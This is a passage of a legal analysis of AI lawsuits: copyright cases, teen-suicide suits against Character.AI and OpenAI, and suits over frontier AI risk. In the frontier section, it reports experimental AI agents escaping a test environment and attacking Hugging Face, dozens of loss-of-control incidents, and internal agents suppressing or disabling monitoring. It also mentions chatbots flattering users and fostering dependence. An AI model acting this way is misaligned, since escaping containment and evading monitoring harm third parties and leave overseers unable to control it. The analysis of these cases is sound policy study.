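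The parties have spent much longer on discovery. In late 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, after months of argument about users' privacy. The publishers wanted them partly to see how often the chatbot reproduces their articles, which bears directly on market harm. Cutting this stage short would have saved time but lost some of the best evidence in the case.

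Cases also take longer because training data, source code and licensing contracts are commercially sensitive. The lawyers negotiate over who may read them, and then over what to black out in each public filing. Other developers and publishers can learn little from evidence they can't see, so they depend more on the eventual ruling.

After an appeal, the wait for a national answer depends on the Supreme Court, which decided only 47 copyright cases between 1916 and 2022. Yelderman explains that new questions seldom get there because the first appeals court to decide one has no earlier appellate ruling to disagree with. Since the Second and Ninth Circuits handle more than half of all copyright appeals, a conflict between circuits can take many years to appear.

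When the networks asked the Supreme Court to review Cablevision's victory, they warned that businesses built on the ruling would soon be almost impossible to uproot. In 2009 the justices followed the government's advice to wait for more decisions. In 2014 they ruled against Aereo, which had closely followed the Second Circuit's reasoning in the Cablevision case. An earlier decision might have saved Aereo's investors nearly $100 million, though the 2009 case involved a different service.

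A single appeals court can sometimes settle a question in practice. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit held that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy, which meant that independent repair companies could infringe copyright by switching on a customer's machine. Companies elsewhere could have challenged this, but they asked Congress for an exception instead and got one five years later. Publishers and AI developers have far more money at stake, so the losing side is less likely to accept one circuit's ruling.

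### Ways to get an earlier ruling

A preliminary injunction is the quickest way to get a ruling, but the plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win and that it faces harm money can't repair. In March 2025 a California judge refused to stop Anthropic from using music publishers' lyrics in training because the publishers hadn't shown harm of that kind. Licensing deals may make such harm even harder to show, since they suggest that money would be enough.

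The judge also has to write the order before hearing all the evidence. According to Jotwell, some of Carrier's interviewees thought the courts were right about Napster but that the injunction went too far. It required Napster to block every infringing file, whereas an order to use its best efforts might have left room for a lawful service. An early win doesn't settle everything, either. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a supply chain designation of Anthropic, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

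Early appeals can produce a precedent without a trial. In the Ross case, the Third Circuit ruled 19 months after Judge Bibas's second decision on fair use, when the dispute over the remaining headnotes had not yet gone to a jury. But appeals judges must decide without any evidence a trial would have revealed. If they send the case back, the parties may also go through two appeals instead of one.

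A judge can have the parties gather evidence on one decisive issue first. Alsup did something similar in *Bartz*, ruling on fair use before deciding whether the three authors could represent a larger group of copyright owners. That helps explain why he needed only ten months. But this approach works badly if the parties misjudge what evidence will matter. In *Kadrey*, the authors barely prepared the market dilution argument that Chhabria considered most promising, and an even shorter schedule would have made such mistakes more likely.

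The parties can also simplify a test case, as both sides did in the Cablevision dispute. The networks claimed only that Cablevision itself infringed, not that it was liable for helping its customers infringe, and Cablevision gave up its fair use defence. The trial judge ruled within ten months and the Second Circuit about 17 months later, but neither court decided the two questions the parties had dropped, which mattered greatly to other companies.

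In June 2020 the UK's financial regulator asked the High Court in England whether common insurance policies covered businesses that had closed because of the pandemic. The regulator and eight insurers agreed on sample policies and most of the facts, and the UK Supreme Court gave the final ruling seven months after the regulator's request. US federal courts can't answer hypothetical questions, but a publisher and an AI developer with a real dispute could agree on facts in the same way. They would find it much harder than the regulator and insurers did, because fair use depends partly on market harm, which they disagree about.

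Congress can also force a quick decision by putting a date in a statute. In April 2024 it passed a law that would ban TikTok the following January unless the app's Chinese owner sold it, and sent any challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court ruled in December, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote that "I cannot profess the kind of certainty I would like to have", because the Court had only a few days after the argument to write its opinion. The justices could at least rely on evidence Congress and the executive branch had already gathered. A deadline for a fair use case would have to leave the parties time to collect evidence about sales and licences, because judges would otherwise have to guess at market harm.

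## What lawsuits have changed in AI products and training data

Lawsuits have changed what AI companies store, what they sell and what they let teenagers do, but judges have ordered few of these changes. Most come from settlements, or from decisions companies made while they were being sued. A settlement binds only those who signed it, and a company can usually reverse its own decision, so neither gives other companies a rule to follow.

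### What judges ordered

The court order that affected the most people changed which chat records OpenAI kept, not how ChatGPT works. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the New York copyright case, ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat records it would normally delete. Until then, OpenAI had erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The news publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats, and those chats could be evidence of market harm.

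The order covered free accounts and most ordinary paid ones, but not ChatGPT's versions for large companies and universities. Millions of people outside the case could no longer have a conversation erased. One user asked to join the case to object, but Wang refused. OpenAI resumed its normal deletion practice on 26 September 2025 but had to keep the chats it had already saved. The parties then argued over how many of those chats the publishers could read. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) suggested this dispute could become the first significant test of when a company must hand over AI logs, which matters to any business whose staff use AI tools.

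A judge can act within days on a small request. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. The following week a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

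In January 2025, Anthropic agreed with music publishers to keep its filters against reproducing song lyrics and to use them on new models. A judge made the agreement binding while the case continued, which puts it somewhere between a settlement and an order. Anthropic was already using the filters, so the agreement mainly prevented it from dropping them later.

### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to end the authors' claims over pirated books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California took over the case after Alsup retired and gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works and estimates about $3,000 for each. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites a calculation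 of $3,127 per claimed work after legal fees and other costs. An author usually splits that equally with the publisher if their contract is still in force. Some lawyers have appealed over fees, and one copyright owner has appealed against the settlement itself, which could delay the payments.

Under the settlement, Anthropic has to destroy its pirated copies of the listed books, but it doesn't have to change its models. It told the court that it had not used any part of the two pirated collections to train a model it has released commercially. Some copyright owners wanted the judge to make Anthropic delete models, credit sources in Claude's answers or pay for licences. She refused because the settlement did not provide for any of that.

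The owners gave up only their claims over past copying. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. Owners of books not on the list keep all their claims. The list included only books whose copyright had been registered in the United States in time, which excluded many of the books Anthropic had downloaded. Writer Beware reports that a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own suits.

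Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement quickly became smaller relative to its revenue. By Wilf-Townsend's figures, it equalled between two and four and a half months of revenue when the company settled, and about four weeks of revenue by the end of March 2026. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

For a developer deciding how to get books, the price of buying them may be a better comparison than revenue. Anthropic could have bought many of these books second-hand for a few dollars each and scanned them, which Alsup held to be fair use. Instead, it is paying about $3,000 for each one it pirated. If it had lost at trial, it could have owed up to $150,000 a work, the maximum for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion in total.

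The suit did not cause Anthropic's switch to printed books. The company hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project in February 2024, six months before the authors sued. According to Alsup's fair use ruling, it had already become wary, for legal reasons, of training on pirated books. The risk of being sued therefore changed where Anthropic got its books. The suit later made it pay for the pirated books and destroy them.

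It is harder to tell whether the settlement changed what other developers do. It set no precedent (The Next Web, *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*), but it may have encouraged plaintiffs. *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) lists new suits by publishers and authors against Meta in May 2026, over books it allegedly took from pirate libraries, and against Google in July 2026.

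### Music generators

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written requests, in June 2024. The record companies alleged that both services had trained on their recordings without permission. Independent musicians have sued too, including the country musician Anthony Justice, whose suit against Suno focuses on artists outside the big labels, according to Mishcon de Reya.

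Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, sixteen months after suing. Udio agreed to launch a service in 2026 that would be trained on licensed music and wouldn't let songs leave the platform. It switched off downloads immediately, but after customers complained, it gave them 48 hours to save the songs they had already made.

Warner settled with Udio that November and with Suno a week later. Suno promised to introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. It also agreed to limit downloads to paying customers and cap each customer's monthly total. Universal and Sony did not join the Suno deal.

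These settlements went further than *Bartz* because Suno agreed to replace its models. A judge rejected the Google Books settlement because it would have bound thousands of absent authors. The music settlements avoided that problem because a few record companies own a large share of popular recordings and could make private deals without a judge's approval. Book authors are far too scattered to do the same.

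The lawsuits very probably caused the download limits, since no statute required them and customers disliked them. The lawsuits' role in the move to licensed training data is less certain. ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices, launched a music generator in August 2025 with licences from independent labels and a music publisher, although no record company had sued it. It may have learned from what happened to Suno and Udio, or it may have wanted the labels as business partners.

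### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it heavily for months before he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and by then Google had rehired them, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Garcia alleged that the app's design was defective and that its characters passed themselves off as real people.

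Whether a chatbot is a product matters because sellers of defective products can face strict liability. That rule developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In 1991, for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had eaten a poisonous species.

In a May 2025 ruling, seven months after Garcia sued, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check would presumably count as a defect in the app. A model's tendency to encourage users to depend on it is harder to classify, since it appears only in the model's words.

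The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. The Free Speech Center reports that Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech as part of its defence. She also kept Google in the case.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, from the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, predicts that the ruling will bring more suits and warns that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

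No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Conway dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases.

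### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

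Their *First Amended Complaint* makes its main claims, defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. The negligence claims could survive if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The disagreement is factual, so a court will need the full chat history and probably medical experts to settle it.

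In January 2026 a judge coordinated the case with 12 others, although one plaintiffs' lawyer objected, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). That August, nearly a year after the Raines sued, another judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Reports of the case up to then mention no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is protected speech.

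Coordination has not put all the related claims before one judge. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state court is handling the claim over her death, while his estate is suing over his suicide in federal court. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that the federal judge refused in April 2026 to wait for the state case because he doubted it would resolve everything. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and the same user.

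### Why the chatbots changed

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed how they treat teenagers and people in distress while these suits were pending.

| Date | Change | What it affected | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adjusts its models for minors and adds a reminder after an hour's use | Model and product | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Model | Families in Texas sue |
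| March 2025 | Character.AI offers parents a weekly summary of their child's use | Product | No new event; suits pending |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems in acute distress | Product | The Raines sue; regulators and senators ask questions |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress | Model | The same |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Product | Federal inquiry; new California law; Senate bill |
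| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating which users are under 18 | Product | California's law takes effect |

The evidence that lawsuits prompted Character.AI's changes is strongest for the two in 2024. The company announced the first on the day Garcia sued and the second within days of the Texas suit, before regulators had taken much interest. Even then, the effect of the lawsuit is hard to separate from that of the press coverage, because reporters were writing about Garcia's complaint.

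Character.AI faced many pressures besides the lawsuit when it stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats. The decision came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but much sooner after a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies and a new California law on companion chatbots. The company announced the ban the day after senators introduced a bill to keep minors off such chatbots altogether, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons.

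Some of that pressure had come from the lawsuits. Garcia testified to the Senate in September 2025, while her suit was pending, and the exhibits to Garcia (2025) include her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss it. She had also campaigned for the California law. She might have spoken out without suing, but she would have had fewer documents to show the senators.

OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, which suggests that the suit or the coverage of it affected at least the timing. But 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before. Soon afterwards, the attorneys general of California and Delaware raised the recent deaths with OpenAI. They had more immediate power over the company than any judge in San Francisco did, because OpenAI needed both of them not to oppose its restructuring plan.

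Companies can also change a model without anyone suing. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it had made the chatbot far too flattering.

A company that makes its chatbot safer during a lawsuit takes some legal risk. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. In California's state courts, that rule doesn't cover strict product liability, so the Raines may be able to use the parental controls OpenAI added to argue to a jury that such controls were possible all along. OpenAI perhaps accepted that risk because another injury would have cost it more.

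### How long social media cases took to reach a jury

The social media suits are the best guide to how long the chatbot cases might take. For years, website owners relied on Section 230, a 1996 statute that generally protects them from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs got round it by suing over an app's design instead of its content. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit accepted a version of that argument in a case about a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed.

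Many families and school districts then sued Meta, Google and other companies, and judges consolidated the federal cases in 2022. The first California state trial began in January 2026. That March, when Instagram was 15 years old, juries in California and New Mexico reached the verdicts against Meta and Google that Wilf-Townsend mentions.

In August, following the verdicts, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how young people can use its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later that month, Meta went on trial in Oakland against four of the 29 states that had sued it in 2023. It settled in less than ten days without admitting wrongdoing, Tech Policy Press reports.

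Meta's agreement with 47 states and several other jurisdictions could cost the company up to $17.1 billion. It generally limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and blocks their access from midnight to 6 am, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The judge entered it as a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, so the court can punish Meta for breaking it. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes.

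These limits cover most American teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, more than any single trial court ruling could reach, but they bind only Meta. Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same restrictions, arguing that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another. Napster's users similarly moved to other services in 2001.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and attorneys general from eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that many of the claims resemble those against Meta. The states allege that OpenAI misled parents about safety, built dependence through flattery and collected children's data without proper consent. The changes OpenAI made under pressure haven't stopped new suits, and the states complain that some of its safeguards are easy to get round.

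The states' case against Meta took about two years and ten months to reach trial. At that pace, the Raines would get to a jury around June 2028 and the eight states around August 2029. These cases may move faster because the social media plaintiffs have already tested the design argument. Section 230 may protect OpenAI less than it protects social media companies, since ChatGPT writes its own replies. But the eight states and Florida are suing in nine separate state courts, and the first judge's ruling won't bind the other eight courts.

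### Models and the products around them

Most of these changes didn't alter the models themselves. The exceptions are Suno's promise to retire its existing models and the voluntary updates at Character.AI and OpenAI. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't get any models deleted. In 2021, however, a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, made the photo storage company Everalbum delete face recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent.

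Lawyers find it easier to negotiate over product features than over a model's behavior. They can write a two-hour limit or a cap on downloads into a settlement, and a judge can check whether the company complied. It is much harder to specify how a model should respond to a lonely teenager, and harder still to test whether it does.

A control on the product can also outlast the model. ChatGPT's parental controls work with whichever model OpenAI puts behind them, whereas the company has to teach each new model to handle distress. But product controls protect only that product's users. OpenAI also sells other developers access to its models, and ChatGPT's parental controls don't cover teenagers using those developers' apps.

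## Whether courts can reach the risks of frontier AI

The lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots concern products that people already use. But some of the most serious risks of frontier AI come from models still in testing, or from accidents so large that no company could pay for the damage.

For a lawsuit to change what a frontier developer does, somebody must be entitled to sue. They must prove that the developer has caused harm or is about to. If they want compensation, the developer has to be able to pay. If they want safer models, the judge needs a remedy that affects how the company trains or uses them. The table applies these requirements to three kinds of danger.

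| Requirement | Security breach by AI agents | Catastrophe larger than the firm's assets | Dangerous model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone entitled to sue | The victim or the state | Survivors or the state | Perhaps the state |
| Harm, past or imminent | Yes | Usually only afterwards | Often none yet |
| Proof of cause | Likely, from computer logs | Depends on the disaster | Depends on outsiders finding out |
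| Ability to pay | Yes, if the damage is modest | No | Irrelevant until someone is hurt |
| Remedy that reaches training or use | An injunction | Too late, unless a judge acts on a prediction | An injunction, if anyone knows to ask |

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked it over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it found out days later from Hugging Face.

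OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit ten weeks later, on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer crime law and on a statute in force since January 2026. The newer statute bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm".

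That removes one excuse, but the computer crime law applies to someone who gains access "knowingly", and OpenAI can point out that it didn't know about the attack. LASST also doesn't own the computers the agents broke into, so OpenAI may well argue that LASST isn't entitled to sue. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, just under four months after OpenAI's announcement. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids both of LASST's problems. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old ground of liability for interfering with rights that a community shares. The state can sue under either without having lost anything itself.

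Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, but in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removes some safeguards from its models when experimenting with them. The nuisance claim is that these experiments endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

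The state wants an injunction, an order to remove the danger, repayment of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI.

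But a judge could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. The penalty would then depend on how widely OpenAI had advertised its safeguards and hardly at all on how dangerous its tests were.

### What a judge could order OpenAI to do

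The injunction matters more than the penalties. The easiest order to write would make OpenAI keep its own promises. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its safety policy calls for. A judge could order that monitoring without inventing a safety standard. But a developer can reduce its exposure to this kind of suit by promising less.

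The nuisance claim could support a broader order, because the judge could require whatever steps are needed to remove the danger. The two sides' experts would probably disagree about what those steps are. Nuisance suits can also be very slow. Santa Clara County sued paint makers over lead in people's homes in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

If California's case against OpenAI moved at the pace of the states' case against Meta, it would reach trial around September 2029. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved many times. A preliminary injunction could come much sooner, and in California courts the state can get one more easily than a private plaintiff can. If the state will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, judges start by presuming that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

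OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This objection is a weak answer to a claim of deception, because other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's statements true. It is a better criticism of relying on lawsuits, because an injunction would bind only OpenAI and its competitors could keep running similar tests.

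### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI changed its practices well before California sued.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training | |
| 26 August | Published a report on the attack and promised tighter isolation and monitoring | |
| September | | California opened an investigation; Florida asked a judge to restrict new models |
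| 25 September | Announced a pause in training its most capable models | |
| 29–30 September | | LASST sued; California served a subpoena |
| 1 October | Ended the pause | |
| November | Set out new safety rules | Nonprofits and California sued |

OpenAI took the August measures before anyone had sued over the break-in. Its lawyers could see that suits were likely, but the company had more immediate reasons to act. Some of its agents had attacked another business, and others had gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. Any company would want to stop that even if nobody could sue.

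The September pause has a closer connection to a lawsuit. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused after that filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it paused because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, and Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

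Liability may better explain why the new rules take the form they do than why they were adopted. OpenAI now requires a safety case (a written argument backed by evidence) and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. A safety case could help a company show a jury that it had been careful, but it could also hurt the company if it records a danger that managers then ignored. Ramakrishnan worries that this risk discourages companies from investigating.

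OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. No judge has imposed requirements this specific on an AI developer. But OpenAI can drop these measures at any time, so the most useful thing California could win may be a consent judgment that makes them binding.

### Asking a judge to stop development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from building more capable AI. They also want the court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

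The nonprofits want a remedy before a catastrophe, so they need evidence about the future. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of it from the defendants' own executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. A judge can hold a company to what its executives admit, but such a general estimate doesn't show which model would cause the harm, or how.

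The nonprofits also have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have needed to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by holding that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time and other resources to respond to a threat to its mission. A group that campaigns on AI safety might meet that test.

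Federal courts are stricter about who can sue. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by a man who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The judges held that speculative fear of future harm gave him no right to sue, and that an order against the US government wouldn't have helped him because the government didn't control the collider. Since the Hugging Face attack, plaintiffs worried about AI can cite more than speculation. But an order against five American companies would still leave foreign developers free to continue.

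Courts have occasionally stopped a risky experiment before anyone got hurt. In 1984 a federal judge blocked University of California scientists from releasing genetically engineered bacteria on a potato field, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year. The judges didn't have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous, because a statute required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of what they approved, and the National Institutes of Health had not done so properly. The field test went ahead in 1987. A statute requiring a similar assessment before a large training run would let a judge stop the run without predicting what the model would do.

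Without one, the judge would have to define "more capable", choose a test for it and supervise five companies. California judges can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make them take over the work of a regulatory agency. The trial judge in the Sony case gave much the same reason for not ruling on every use of a video recorder.

A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If courts accept that theory, developers could face legal risk for coordinating a pause that none of them wants to take alone.

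### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts address catastrophic risk by making developers pay more for smaller accidents. If an accident that a company can pay for came from the same weakness that could cause a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of harm for which no later judgment could recover damages. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to fix the weakness beforehand.

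A simplified version of the calculation shows how this might work. Let p be the chance of a modest accident, c the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and y the firm's assets. If the same precautions would prevent both, the extra damages for each modest accident should be

c × (H − y) / p

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and the firm has $20 billion. Suppose also that a modest accident has a 10% chance of happening and would do $10 million of damage.

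| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm the firm could not pay for | Extra damages per modest accident | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $98 million | $980 million | 98 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $9.8 million | $98 million | 9.8 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.98 million | $9.8 million | About 1 to 1 |

*An illustration with invented figures.*

The award depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of a catastrophe, and experts on AI disagree about that chance by much more than a factor of 100, so a jury would have very little basis for choosing a number. Weil's supporters can reply that a regulator has to make the same estimate when deciding how much safety to require, and that awarding only ordinary damages in effect assumes the chance is zero.

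The Constitution is a harder obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards would be lawful at ten or more times the compensation, which would rule out the top row. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and most of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside it. California also generally reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, whereas Weil would allow them without any of these. A legislature could avoid some of these limits by creating a civil penalty for near misses, payable to the state.

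The agents apparently did limited damage to Hugging Face, so ordinary compensation might be small, although the same containment failure could have done much more harm. Large awards for near misses could account for that risk, but their main practical weakness is that they would give developers a strong reason to hide such incidents. OpenAI had kept quiet about most of its 80 incidents even without such a rule. Near-miss damages would probably need a reporting duty, with a penalty for concealment that exceeds the award a company could avoid by staying silent.

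They also do nothing about a catastrophe that comes without warning, or one that follows near misses too different for a court to connect.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil also wants courts to treat training and deploying some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable for the harm these activities caused.

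Strict liability has the clearest advantage over negligence when nobody knows how to make a system safe. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the harm its system still causes, so it has no financial reason to wait for better methods. Strict liability gives it a reason to wait by making it pay for that harm. The victim also doesn't have to prove what a careful AI company would have done.

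One objection to strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit of their models. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might hold back systems whose benefits to everyone else outweigh the danger. Governments could subsidise useful research without making accident victims bear the losses, though that assumes governments can tell which research deserves it. Strict liability also doesn't help victims who can't prove which company's model was involved, and no victim can collect more than the company has.

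Compulsory insurance, which Weil and Trout both favour, would increase the amount victims could collect. But Anthropic warned investors in a November 2026 share filing, cited by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance would therefore need a cap. American nuclear operators' own policies and shared pool provide about $16 billion, which would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion harm.

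A capped policy would still give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But California doesn't let companies insure against punitive awards, so the policy couldn't cover near-miss damages, which are punitive, unless the legislature changed that rule.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a model for its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. If the model behaves dangerously during internal use, there may be no customer or neighbour to complain. Boone notes that in early October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Nobody outside OpenAI had suffered an obvious injury from this, so a suit for damages would have had no basis.

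California's suit comes closer to reaching these risks because it is about how OpenAI tests unreleased models. The state can sue without an injured customer, and an injunction could cover internal experiments directly. But the state learned about those experiments largely because some of the agents got out of OpenAI's network and Hugging Face reported it.

Even so, getting the facts has been difficult. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He says that by the time he sued, the company had provided mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge can enforce a subpoena, but investigators first have to know enough to ask for the right documents. Employees can tip them off, at some risk to their careers. A statutory duty to report serious incidents would work better, because it would apply to every developer and wouldn't depend on an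 escape.

### The designation of Anthropic

Courts moved much faster when a frontier developer was the plaintiff. Early in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department refused and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the label within weeks. Wilf-Townsend calls the label overbroad and retaliatory.

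The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which led to two cases. In August the California court held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Because the rulings concern separate designations, Anthropic could win one case and still be designated under the other statute. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

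These cases met nearly every requirement in the table above. The government had harmed Anthropic directly and immediately, and there was no doubt about who had done it. A judge could give an effective remedy just by cancelling the decision, without years of discovery into how Claude works.

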